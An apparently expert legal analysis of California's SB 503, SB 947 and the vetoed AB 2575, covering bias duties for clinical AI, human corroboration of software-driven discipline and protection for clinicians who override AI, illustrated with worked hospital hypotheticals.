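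The first duty is also limited to systems "developed for use by deployers". TechNet, the industry group that also opposed AB 1979, had complained that earlier wording might cover any company whose AI someone used in healthcare. The final wording largely solves that problem but leaves a gap. If a doctor asks an ordinary consumer chatbot for a diagnosis, its maker can say it did not develop the product for clinics, and neither the maker nor the clinic would have to look for bias under SB 503. The duty would cover a company that builds a diagnostic product for hospitals on the same language model.

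#### What the documents must contain

For each identified system, the developer must state its intended uses and its known or foreseeable risks. The supporting documentation must cover:

- the types of data used for training, in summary, and how well they represent different groups where demographic data exist;
- how the developer evaluated performance, limitations and the mitigation of bias;
- how it judged whether its data sources were suitable and possibly biased, also in summary;
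- the system's intended benefits and expected outputs;
- the risks of biased impacts and what the developer did about them;
- how customers should use and monitor the system and reduce its risks;
- anything else reasonably necessary for customers to understand the outputs and monitor for bias.

The second item requires the developer to explain how it evaluated the system but does not expressly require it to give the results for each group. A hospital would need those results to know whether the tool works for its patients. The hospital's best legal basis for requesting them is the last item, because monitoring a tool for unequal error rates is difficult without knowing what rates to expect.

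Developers may meet the documentation duty by following nationally recognized or widely adopted industry standards on bias testing and healthcare AI, provided that many different interests have agreed on those standards. Alternatively, they may supply the results of regular impact assessments that use accepted methods. *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)*, a September 2025 analysis from the California Legislature, mentions one possible template. The Coalition for Health AI, a national group of health systems, companies and patient advocates, had drafted a "model card" that summarizes a product much as a nutrition label does. Either option covers only the documentation duty, so a developer with a complete card would still have to try to reduce the bias it describes.

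A hospital that develops a system for internal use doesn't have to write the supporting documentation if it already has equivalent information readily available. It must still look for bias, mitigate it and monitor the system. A court would probably count the hospital as a developer even if it argued that it didn't produce the tool for "commercial or public use", because the exemption for in-house systems would otherwise have little purpose.

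### A skin-lesion classifier

Suppose a company sells software that estimates the risk of melanoma from photographs of moles. Most of its training images show light skin. In the company's test, 950 of 1,000 melanomas are on light skin and 50 are on dark skin. The software catches 90 percent of the melanomas on light skin and 60 percent of those on dark skin. Its overall rate is 88.5 percent, and someone who saw only that figure might be reassured without knowing that the software misses two in five melanomas on dark skin.

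The risk is foreseeable even if the company never calculated the separate rates. The reparations task force, which the privacy committee's analysis quotes, reported that dermatology textbooks and journals often leave out images of disease on darker skin. Race and color are protected characteristics, so the company must make reasonable efforts to reduce the difference. It could collect more images of dark skin, retrain the model and test it again on each group. If it can't get enough images before the launch, it could restrict the product's intended use or warn doctors not to rely on a low-risk result for a patient with dark skin.

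Suppose a hospital plans to buy the product in March 2027 and is comparing vendors in January. It would be wise to ask for the documents then, while it can still choose another product. The law requires the documents on request or at the initial sale, "whichever is earlier", so a request can evidently come before the sale, though the company might object that the hospital is not yet a deployer because it isn't using the software. A hospital that bought the same software in 2025 would also be wise to ask in January, since its initial sale took place before the law applied.

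The documents should show that few of the training images are of dark skin. The hospital can compare that with its own patients and ask for detection rates by skin tone. If it buys the product anyway, it must monitor the results, which is difficult. Records often list a patient's race but not their skin tone, and race is only a rough guide to skin tone. A hospital might also see only a handful of melanomas on dark skin in a year, too few to distinguish bias from chance. It could combine its results with those of other hospitals or test the software on photographs with known diagnoses.

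Meanwhile, the hospital could have a dermatologist examine suspicious moles on dark skin regardless of the software's score. This would be proportionate to the danger of missing a cancer and would cost much less than abandoning the tool for everyone. But if those patients had to wait months for the dermatologist, the delay would put them at a new disadvantage.

In October, the company releases a version trained on many more images of dark skin. That is a material update, so the company must provide new documents. The hospital should check the new version before dropping its precautions. If the hospital retrains the model itself, it may become a developer as well as a deployer, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system.

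Suppose the software misses a Black patient's melanoma, and he sues for discrimination. Neither the company nor the hospital can use its compliance with SB 503 as a defense. He would still have to prove discrimination, which could be difficult because California courts generally require intent under the Unruh Act. Malpractice may be his better claim against the hospital, but the hospital could still cite its testing and precautions as evidence of reasonable care, because SB 503 bars the compliance defense only in discrimination claims.

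### Testing, audits and reports that lawmakers dropped

The enacted law has no fixed schedule for testing and sends no reports to the state. Earlier versions had one or the other.

| Version | Tools covered | Main outside check or testing rule |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2025 | Any tool supporting clinical decisions, automated or not | Developers test for bias at least every three years |
| July 17, 2025 | AI for clinical decisions or allocating healthcare resources | Independent audit every year from 2030, with a public summary |
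| September 4, 2025 | Same | Reports to the state health department, beginning in 2027 |
| Final (August 2026) | Clinical decision support systems | None; developers give documents to deployers |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) explains that the April version copied much of a federal nondiscrimination rule and added the test every three years. That version focused on tools whose inputs measured a protected characteristic, which was a poor way to find bias like the kind Obermeyer and colleagues found, since it arose without race as an input. By July, lawmakers had changed the criterion to whether a system posed a foreseeable risk of biased impacts, and the final text kept this better criterion. It also dropped the word "unintended" from the definition of a biased impact, so the definition also covers intended harm.

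The Legislature did not pass the bill in 2025. The Assembly approved the final version 70 to 1 on August 24, 2026, and the Senate accepted the changes 39 to 0 the next day. According to CalMatters' transcript of the debate, *Senate Floor* (2026), Weber Pierson told senators that the amendments had removed the health department's enforcement role and all reporting requirements.

Some online summaries still describe annual reports as a requirement of SB 503. According to GovBuddy's summary, marked as verified on October 2, 2026, deployers must report annually to "the department", which will publish the reports. The enacted text further down the same page contains no such requirement. *California SB 503*, an entry in the AGORA tracker, also describes annual reports, but the summary is labeled as machine-written and unreviewed.

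### The argument over audits

The privacy committee proposed the audits in July 2025 because it doubted that anyone could otherwise tell whether developers were meeting the required standard. Many users of clinical AI lack the expertise to judge a vendor's work. The committee chose 2030 as the start date to give an auditing industry four years to develop. It wanted to cover only the largest and best-funded organizations but ran short of time, so its text covered developers generally.

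The September 2025 analysis cites evidence of the problem SB 503 was meant to solve. An August 2022 survey by the state's attorney general found that hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased and knew little about the underlying models. The 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues supports the same case. They could explain the bias only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They note that companies usually keep such algorithms secret, which forces researchers to study them from the outside.

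The hospitals had supported the bill before this change. In August 2025, the California Hospital Association objected in *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) that developers would pass the cost of audits on to hospitals, and through them to public insurance, but it gave no estimate of that cost. The association knew of only one company in California that claimed to do such audits, and said there were no accepted standards for auditors or for the AI's performance. The University of California feared that audits would discourage its medical centers from developing their own tools, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025).

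ATA Action (2025), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote on the same day as the hospitals. It asked whether an audit would have to take place during development or only before release, and why a product already on the market needed a new audit every year. It also worried about giving unreleased software to an auditor whose qualifications the bill did not define.

Both groups identified a flaw in the text. A developer had to submit its AI system to an auditor, but the auditor had to decide whether the developer had made reasonable efforts, which is different from evaluating the system. An auditor who reviewed only those efforts might approve a biased tool whose developer had followed every procedure. Testing the tool itself would require patient data and some agreement on how much inequality was acceptable. Lawmakers could have fixed the wording, so the flaw was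 a better reason to rewrite the audit requirement than to delete it.

The shortage of qualified auditors was a stronger objection in 2025 than it is now. CBS News reported that the audit bills Newsom signed earlier in September 2026 create a framework for independent assessments of AI and a state registry of auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry bill and chaired the committee that had proposed the audits in SB 503, said the state could not let industry "grade its own homework". SB 503 still largely lets developers assess their own systems, but a hospital could require an outside audit in its purchase contract.

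### The industry's remaining objections

With the audits removed, the hospital association, the California Medical Association and Kaiser Permanente supported the final bill. ATA Action did not, and in a letter of September 4, 2026, it asked Newsom to veto the bill, giving three reasons (ATA Action, 2026).

It first argued that the law would expose trade secrets because it doesn't keep the documents confidential. The risk seems modest, because developers must give the documents to deployers, not the public, and can describe training data in high-level summaries. The law also lets them ask customers to sign confidentiality agreements. A public hospital may be less able to promise secrecy, since people can request its records, so an express protection would have been useful.

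The letter also called the definition of a biased impact unworkable because it refers to an effect on "an individual". One patient's bad outcome can have many clinical causes, so a single case rarely proves bias. This problem is less serious because the law's duties concern the risk of biased impacts, not each bad outcome. A developer or hospital can estimate that risk by comparing error rates between groups.

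ATA Action wanted developers to be able to meet the state's requirements with documents prepared for federal regulators. SB 503 doesn't automatically accept those documents, but a developer can reuse any that contain the required information. For many products, the added work may mostly involve supplying missing information about bias and representation.

### Duties without a named enforcer

Section 22758 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty, while AB 1979 at least gives the medical boards a role. The September 2025 analysis noted that no state agency specifically oversees developers of clinical AI, and that only the boards that license doctors regulate physicians' offices. The reports to the health department in an earlier version of the bill would have partly filled this gap, although that version did not require the department to test any system itself.

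The cost of enforcement may help explain why the department lost its role. The department estimated that enforcing the July 2025 version would cost about $9.3 million a year at first and require about 47 staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The work would have included writing regulations to define "reasonable efforts". Developers and hospitals now have to interpret the phrase themselves, at least until a court considers it.

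A public prosecutor could try to treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, as with AB 1979. For most hospitals, though, the practical remedy will be their contract with the vendor. A large health system can refuse to buy a product until the vendor supplies the error rates, or demand a refund if the documents prove false. A small clinic that needs the software has much less power to make these demands.

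### Would SB 503 cover the 2019 algorithm?

Weber Pierson's fact sheet relies heavily on the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, but the enacted law may not cover the algorithm they examined. The September 2025 version clearly would have, because it included AI used for "health care resource allocation", and the algorithm was used to choose patients for a limited program. The final text replaced those words with the definition it shares with AB 1979, which covers only clinical decisions about timing, diagnosis or treatment.

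A vendor would argue that the algorithm allocates places in a program rather than recommending treatment, and that lawmakers deliberately removed such tools from the bill. Patients could answer that extra appointments and closer attention from nurses are part of treatment. Their argument is strongest for people between the 55th and 97th percentiles, because a doctor used the score to help decide whether they needed the program. Above the 97th percentile, the hospital put patients forward automatically, so the vendor could say that the score aided no clinical decision. The patients probably have the better argument, since the same system served both groups and a doctor's use of it for one group should be enough for the law to cover it.

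The final law may not cover other examples that lawmakers used to justify the bill. The privacy committee cited software that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that a clinic could double-book their slots. The University of California, San Francisco found that the software double-booked poor and marginalized patients more often than others. The final law probably excludes this software because it exempts appointment management that needs no professional licence. It may also exclude the 2007 birth calculator, because a fixed formula may not count as artificial intelligence. The April 2025 version of the bill would have covered the calculator whether or not it was automated.

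Insurers also bought the cost algorithm, but SB 503 does not apply to them. The July 2025 version defined a deployer as any person or corporation that used AI for clinical decisions or resource allocation, which, as worded, included health plans. The final definition covers only facilities, clinics and physicians' practices. An insurer that used the same biased scores to choose members for its own care program would have no duty under SB 503 to look for the bias, monitor it or correct it.

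## How SB 947 requires human review of discipline and dismissal

Hospitals can use software to judge their staff, for example by scoring how quickly nurses complete their records, how often they arrive late or how patients rate them. SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, sets rules for employers that rely on such software to discipline or dismiss people. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) contains the law's text, sections 1520 to 1526.7 of the Labor Code. The summary at the top of that page is unreliable because it suggests that a worker's consent can make automated discipline lawful and that workers can sue for damages, and the enacted text provides for neither.

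### Which tools and employers the law covers

SB 947 applies to automated decision systems (ADS), the scoring and recommendation software that AB 1979 also defines, when they materially affect people. The definition covers older statistical methods as well as AI, but excludes databases, calculators, spam filters, and identity and access management tools. A hospital's log of when nurses made each record entry is therefore not an ADS, but a productivity score calculated from that log is one if managers use it in decisions about nurses. Attendance analytics and customer-rating systems could also qualify, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

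The exclusion for access tools may apply to one of the cases lawmakers cited for the bill. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes a Mr. Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working because a manager, since laid off, had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. He lost access to every company system, was escorted out of the building and missed three weeks' pay before the company found the cause. SB 947 might not have helped him, because the system seems to have controlled his access without scoring him. If he was an independent contractor, the final law would not cover him.

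CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) points out that the law sets no minimum number of employees. A doctor with one medical assistant therefore has the same duties as a hospital chain. County hospitals must also comply, as must staffing agencies that supply nurses. A hospital that controls an agency nurse's hours or working conditions also counts as an employer, and the law does not divide the duties between hospital and agency.

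SB 947 covers the University of California only "upon agreement by the regents", who govern it. The state constitution gives the university broad control over its own affairs, so the legislature sometimes asks for its agreement. The university runs some of the state's largest hospitals. Unless the regents agree, a nurse at its San Francisco hospital has none of the protections that the law gives a nurse at the county hospital in the same city.

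### Three forbidden uses

Section 1522 forbids three uses of an ADS outright. These bans also apply to scheduling, pay and other decisions unrelated to discipline.

An employer may not use an ADS to violate labor, safety, employment or civil rights law, or to prevent compliance with it. A hospital would break this rule if its software assigned nurses so many tasks that they could not take their legally required meal breaks. An employer also may not use an ADS to infer an employee's protected status, for example by predicting pregnancy or disability from a pattern of absences.

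The remaining ban is on using an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". The June version of the bill said "predict or take", which might have covered prediction alone. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a product called Perceptryx that rates groups of employees by how likely they are to unionize. Under the final wording, a hospital that rated its wards this way but took no action against anyone could argue that it had not broken the ban. The National Law Review's article on the Act still quotes the older "or".

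This wording would not protect the hospital if it then used the software to punish nurses for organizing. That would break the first ban, because punishing them for organizing would violate labor law.

### Relying "solely" or "primarily" on software

For discipline and dismissal, an employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the software.

| Role of the ADS output in the decision | What SB 947 requires |
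|---|---|
| The only basis | The employer may not make the decision this way |
| The main basis | A human corroborates the decision; the employee gets written notice and, on request, a description of their data |
| A lesser factor | None of these duties |

The ban on relying "solely" on an ADS concerns the basis for a decision, not just who announces it. If a manager approves forty software-recommended suspensions without opening a single file, the hospital has probably broken the ban, because the decisions still rest on the software alone. An employer may rely heavily on AI as long as a person corroborates the decision, so CBS News was too broad in describing the law as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

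SB 947 does not define "primarily". The natural meaning is that the output counted for more than all the other reasons together. A practical test would be whether the hospital would have disciplined the employee without the output, but a court might use a different one.

The review and notice requirements apply only when a hospital primarily relies on an ADS, so hospitals have an incentive to describe a score as one factor among several. Section 1526.1 limits that incentive by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the hospital used an ADS to make the decision, the hospital must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the requirements.

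A drafting slip gives hospitals a weak argument that the burden does not shift when they dismiss someone. SB 947 shifts the burden when an employer used an ADS for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". Deactivation usually means shutting a gig worker out of an app, and lawmakers removed the word from the main duties. But the sentence that shifts the burden also requires proof about the "disciplinary or termination decision", and many dismissals are disciplinary anyway.

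### A nurse with a low charting score

Suppose a hospital's software measures how long nurses take to record each check they make on a patient. The software turns three months of delays into a score out of 100 and recommends a three-day suspension for anyone below 50. One nurse scores 42. Her manager had no concerns about her before, so a suspension would rest primarily on the score, and SB 947 would require someone to corroborate it.

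The reviewer finds in the log that 150 of the worker's 600 entries were more than an hour late. This may be enough, because the law lets the reviewer use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, and the log is the data used to produce the score.

Several accounts describe a stricter rule than the statute's. TechRadar reported that the human must provide their own evidence, and PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reported that a manager must back up the decision with "other evidence". CDF Labor Law told employers that the reviewer will need to examine evaluations, personnel files and witness interviews. The statute lists these only as examples of what the other information "may include". The June version required an "independent investigation", which might explain the stricter accounts.

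Checking the same data can be useful if they are detailed enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a company whose AI cameras penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer could have seen the mistake by watching the video, but not by only rereading the list of incidents. The charting log is more like the list. It might show an arithmetic error, or entries a colleague made under the nurse's login, but it would not show that her ward was short of staff.

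The nurse could argue that confirming the delays is not enough, because the reviewer must "corroborate the decision". The decision is to suspend her, and late entries justify that only if they were her fault and serious enough. The hospital would answer that the next subdivision refers to corroborating "the ADS output", which is only the score. The text supports both readings, so a careful hospital would check staffing records and ask the nurse to explain the delays.

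SB 947 does not require the reviewer to be trained or to be independent of the manager who proposed the suspension. This is a weakness because trained physicians often accepted wrong advice in the experiments on clinical AI, and a manager who already believes a score may be no better at questioning it.

Now suppose the reviewer does check the staffing records. Most of the late entries come from eight shifts when the nurse was caring for patients who were getting worse, and she wrote her notes once they were stable. The log is accurate, but the reviewer concludes that the score is misleading, so the hospital may no longer use the score to discipline her. A senior manager who disagrees cannot simply overrule the reviewer, because the law makes the reviewer's conclusion decisive.

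The hospital could still suspend her for a separate reason, for example if a colleague saw her record a check she never made. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives a simpler example of failed corroboration, in which software reports chronic absenteeism but the employee's file shows protected leave. The article gives the law's starting date as January 1, 2027, but the correct date is July 1.

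### The notice and the complaint

If the reviewer corroborates the decision instead, the hospital must give the nurse a separate, plain-language written notice when it tells her of the suspension. The notice must disclose that the hospital relied primarily on an ADS and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact she can use to ask questions or exercise her right to a description of her data, and state that the hospital may not retaliate. The hospital doesn't have to include her score, the name of the software or the reviewer's reasons.

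The nurse may then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the software used. The hospital would have to say that the software used the times of her entries over three months, and probably how late they were, without identifying any patients. She has no right to the log itself. The June version of the bill would have given her a copy of 12 months of data, the names of the product and its maker, and any completed assessment of its impact. The final law sets no deadline for the description, so it might arrive after she has served the suspension. It gives her no right to appeal or to correct the data.

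If she believes the review was a formality, she can complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage and workplace laws. The hospital admitted in the notice that it relied primarily on the software, so it must prove that it complied, and the reviewer's notes would be its best evidence.

Her position is much harder if the hospital never gave her a notice, because she has to discover that software played a part before the shift in the burden of proof can help her. SB 947 does not require employers to announce the tools they use, so her only clue may be a remark by her manager or a forwarded email.

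The commissioner may investigate, order temporary relief such as postponing the suspension, issue a citation or sue. The attorney general and local prosecutors can also sue. The penalty is $500 per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. If the hospital skipped both the corroboration and the notice, the commissioner could plausibly count two violations and seek $1,000. That is a small sum for a hospital, and many California nurses earn more than $500 in a twelve-hour shift. The commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court to award punitive damages and attorney's fees, which are a more serious threat.

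The nurse cannot sue directly under SB 947. According to the National Law Review's article on SB 947, some employees will probably try to use the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. If courts allow such claims, one nurse could seek penalties for every colleague the hospital disciplined in the same way.

Otherwise, much depends on the commissioner's budget. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) cites an estimate, based on similar bills, that the commissioner's department would need at least millions of dollars a year. For the 2025 bill, the commissioner's office had estimated that it would need at least about $603,000 in the first year, and more if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints a year.

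### Waiver by union contract

Many hospital nurses in California belong to unions. A union contract can replace SB 947 with its own rules, but only if it waives the law in clear terms, sets pay and working conditions, and protects employees from "algorithmic management", a term the law doesn't define. A union might agree to the waiver if the hospital offered something better, such as advance notice of every scoring tool and a right to challenge scores before an arbitrator.

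Local governments and school employers feared that this clause would subject essential hospital systems to contract negotiations and make those systems harder to use. The risk seems limited, because a hospital that does not want to negotiate over its software can follow the statute instead.

### SB 7 and the veto

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the legislature in September 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) describes a much broader bill. It would have required employers to tell workers at least 30 days before first using an ADS for decisions about their pay, schedules, evaluations or most other working conditions. Employers would also have had to keep a list of their systems and notify job applicants if they used one in hiring. The bill covered independent contractors and would have barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input to an ADS for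 employment decisions.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto SB 7. In CalChamber's letter *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), which the California Hospital Association posted on its website, the coalition complained that the bill regulated "even low-risk applications". Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13. He shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools. He also thought the limit on customer ratings would deprive employers of a way to reward good work.

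His other reason was that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly cover automated discipline, and he wanted to see how well they worked first. This reason was weak for hospitals because the rules apply to businesses under California's consumer privacy law, which generally excludes nonprofit and public bodies, and many of the state's hospitals are nonprofit or public. SB 947 leaves those rules in force for the businesses they cover.

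McNerney told Elletson that he would work with the governor's office on a new proposal (*Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The bill that reached its first Senate committee in April 2026 omitted SB 7's advance notices and its rules on job applicants but was stricter in other respects.

| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (March 2026) | SB 947 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
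| Who is protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes | No | No |
| When human review is required | Primary reliance | Any assistance from an ADS | Primary reliance |
| The reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate, from the same data if the employer chooses |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
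| Predicting workers' behavior | No general ban | Banned | No general ban |
| Access to data | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data | Description |
| Lawsuits by workers | No | Yes | No |

By late June, lawmakers had removed workers' right to sue and the limit on customer ratings, the only restriction on ADS use that Newsom's veto message had singled out. Later cuts went further than the message had asked, removing the ban on predicting behavior, the independent investigation and the coverage of contractors, all of which employers had opposed. The Assembly passed the final bill on August 30 by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate agreed the next day by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

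### The arguments and the evidence from hospitals

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Nurses Association supported it. The federation argued that software lets employers manage people faster, more secretly and on a larger scale. It cited Amazon warehouses, where quotas set by algorithms led workers to skip bathroom breaks. It also cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing website, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those managers, 20 percent let it make final decisions without human input.

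The California Hospital Association opposed the bill through a coalition. The employers' best argument was that the March version required a full investigation regardless of whether software had contributed 1 percent or 99 percent of a decision. Restoring the requirement that a decision rely "primarily" on software resolved this. Employers also warned that having to hand over the evidence behind a decision could expose confidential interviews, and the final law dropped that requirement.

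Another objection was that a ban on predicting behavior would stop banks from using software to detect fraud by staff. Hospitals use similar software, which compares drug withdrawals with patients' records to find employees who steal opioids. The enacted law lets hospitals keep using it, but if an alert is the main reason for dismissing a nurse, someone must corroborate the decision first. That is a modest requirement, given that a false accusation could end her career.

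Local governments complained that nobody had given them specific examples of public employers misusing these systems. The evidence about hospitals was thin too. Supporters' example from nursing was ShiftKey, an app nurses use to find shifts, whose algorithm has paid equally qualified nurses differently. That example concerns pay rather than discipline, and although the March version had a rule on pay based on individual workers' data, the final law does not. The law also covers gig nurses only if they are legally employees.

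The empathy score that Kaiser's software gives Nicolle Pillion is closer to what SB 947 regulates, but one employee's account cannot show how common such scores are. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one automated management tool, compared with 79 percent in Europe. Those figures cover many industries and do not measure how often hospitals discipline employees because of a score.

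The weak evidence is a better reason to study hospitals than to exempt them from SB 947. A hospital that never bases discipline mainly on software has little to do under the law beyond avoiding the three forbidden uses. A hospital that does has records its staff cannot easily see, and it could extend the practice to clinical decisions by scoring how often nurses override an AI system. SB 947 would then require a person to corroborate a suspension based mainly on that score, but it would not protect the nurse's decision to override the system, which the vetoed AB 2575 was meant to protect.

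## The vetoed bills on overriding AI and on AI psychotherapy

Newsom vetoed AB 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, and SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla. AB 2575 would have stopped employers from punishing health workers merely for following or overriding the output of clinical AI. It would also have made it harder for developers and hospitals to blame those workers when the software's advice harmed a patient. SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to approve most clinical uses of AI in psychotherapy. The Assembly gave AB 2575 final approval by 51 votes to 16. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0.

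### Punishment for following or overriding AI

GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text. The summary at the top of the page describes disclosure duties and a ban on using AI to replace a worker's judgment, but neither is in that text.

The bill would have barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against someone providing direct patient care "based solely on" that person's decision to follow or override a clinical decision support system's output, provided the worker used professional judgment within their scope of practice. A hospital could not have suspended a nurse simply for closing an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that she thought was wrong, or for acting on an alert that turned out to be false.

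The bill would have protected reliance on AI as well as resistance to it, even though experiments show that clinicians often accept wrong advice. But it preserved each worker's duty to exercise independent judgment, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for neglecting that duty if she accepted a long list of recommendations without reading them.

Workers also still had to meet the standard of care, follow their employer's written policies and comply with the rules of the hospital's medical staff. A policy that required staff to accept the software's output, or forbade them to override it, did not count, so hospitals could not use one to cancel the protection.

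Some policies would have been hard to classify. Suppose a hospital requires nurses to call a doctor within ten minutes of every sepsis alert. A nurse who is sure an alert is false might say this forces her to act on the output. The hospital would answer that she can tell the doctor she believes the alert is false. The hospital has the better argument, because consulting a doctor does not require her to accept the software's conclusion. Her argument would be stronger if the policy required her to start a fixed set of treatments after every alert.

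A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who would have had much the same powers as under SB 947.

### A wrong dose and the question of blame

The liability clause would have added to AB 316, which Newsom signed in 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025) describes AB 316 as preventing developers from escaping liability by claiming that their technology acted autonomously. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law also applies to anyone who modified or used the AI, so a hospital that uses AI cannot make that claim either.

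Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. Because of a programming error, the software ignores kidney function and recommends three times the safe dose for a woman with kidney failure. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the woman has a brain bleed. She survives and sues the developer, the hospital and the doctor. Her medical bills and lost earnings total $600,000, and a jury values her pain and suffering at $400,000.

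The developer might first argue that the model produced that dose on its own, but AB 316 rules out this defense. She still has to prove her case, for example by showing that the developer was careless in testing the software on patients with kidney disease.

The developer might then argue that the doctor's failure to reject the dose was a "superseding cause." In negligence law, this is a later event, usually one so unusual or unforeseeable that it ends the responsibility of whoever made the earlier mistake. If the jury agreed, the developer would owe nothing, and the woman would have to recover her losses from the doctor and the hospital. AB 2575 would have barred both the developer and the hospital from making this argument.

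They could still have argued that the doctor shared the fault. If the jury assigned 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 20 percent to the hospital and 30 percent to the doctor, the developer would owe half of the award for pain and suffering, or $200,000. California generally lets an injured person collect all of her financial losses from any party at fault, so she could also demand the full $600,000 from the developer. The developer could therefore owe up to $800,000, whereas it would have owed nothing if the superseding-cause argument had succeeded. It could then seek their shares of the $600,000 from the hospital and the doctor.

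That argument would probably fail in this case even without AB 2575. A later mistake does not usually end the first party's responsibility if it was foreseeable, and it is easy to foresee that a busy doctor will sometimes approve a computer's mistaken dose, especially given the trials of automation bias. The argument would be stronger if the software had recommended a hundred times the safe dose and the doctor had approved it, when any colleague would have questioned it.

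The clause would therefore have changed the outcome of relatively few trials. It might have mattered more in settlement talks, where a developer can use even a doubtful defense to justify a lower offer. But the bill allowed other evidence "relevant to causation or foreseeability", so a developer could still have made much the same argument to the jury about the doctor's actions without calling them a superseding cause. A developer could also have pointed to clear warnings it had given the hospital about the software's limits.

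The clause did not apply to malpractice claims against individual licensed clinicians, so the doctor in the example would have kept every defense she has now.

### The nurses' case and the hospitals' objections

The California Nurses Association, which sponsored AB 1979, also sponsored AB 2575. In its May fact sheet, *A.B. 2575* (2026), the union said the bill would inform workers when a hospital used AI in patient care, protect their professional judgment and hold developers and deployers responsible for harm. In the union's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, its president, Sandy Reding, called nurses "the last line of defense" for patients. She said nurses catch errors every day, and that employers wanted machines to overrule them and wanted them to keep quiet about it.

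The argument is sound in principle. A hospital that relies on nurses to catch the software's mistakes should not punish them for trying, and suspending one nurse may lead a whole ward to follow the alerts. But the union's statement gives no example of a hospital punishing a nurse for overriding AI, so it does not show how common the problem is. The nurses' argument on liability was partly about fairness, as the union did not want a company to "scapegoat" the worker who had used its product.

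The employers made their case in California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), an August 18 letter to the Senate from a coalition of physicians, hospitals, health plans and life science companies. They wrote that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override AI without review or supervision, and let them ignore information that might save a patient's life.

The danger is real, since clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often failed to follow alerts that experts considered sound. But the final bill would still have allowed hospitals to review overrides. A supervisor could have examined every one, asked the nurse for her reasons and changed the patient's treatment. The bill would have restricted only the action an employer could take against the nurse afterwards, and only if the override was the sole reason for that action.

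The coalition's most serious complaint concerned peer review, in which a hospital's clinicians examine a colleague's work after something has gone wrong. The coalition wrote in its letter that a hospital would face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline, and so could not address the harm caused by a bad override. This overstates the effect of the final text, which preserved the standard of care and the medical staff's rules. If reviewers found that a doctor had dismissed a sepsis alert without examining the patient, the hospital could have disciplined the doctor for skipping the examination.

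He could still have complained to the Labor Commissioner, and the hospital would have had to explain itself to an outside agency. That might have made some hospitals slower to act. But this burden is much smaller than the one the coalition described in its letter, which it wrote before lawmakers amended the bill on August 20, 21 and 28.

The coalition's other main objection in the letter was to paperwork. According to a summary from the California Legislature (2026), the April version of the bill would have required hospitals to give information about each system to anyone who used it or saw its output, including a notice that staff could override it. The coalition argued that the required details were designed for modern AI models and made no sense for older software, and that the cost would fall hardest on the hospitals with the least money. The final bill had no disclosure duties, so these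 objections, which may have been good ones, applied only to earlier versions.

Even after the veto, the California Hospital Association described the bill too broadly. Its bill tracker entry, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, says the bill would have prohibited a hospital from taking action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". The bill would have done so only if the override was the hospital's sole reason for acting, so a hospital could still have punished a nurse for a careless decision. Patients sometimes come to harm after a reasonable decision, and punishing the nurse for that would not make the next patient safer.

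### Newsom's reasons for vetoing AB 2575

According to Holland & Knight's summary of his veto message, Newsom thought the "solely based on" test was impractical and said the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge whether a clinician met the standard of care.

The test would have been a problem for nurses first. Employers seldom have only one reason for discipline, and a hospital that wanted to punish an override could usually find another. If the nurse who closed the sepsis alert had also come back from her break five minutes late that day, and the hospital cited both, she would have had to show that the lateness played no part in the discipline. The word "solely" had been in the bill since at least April, so the difficulty did not come from a last-minute compromise.

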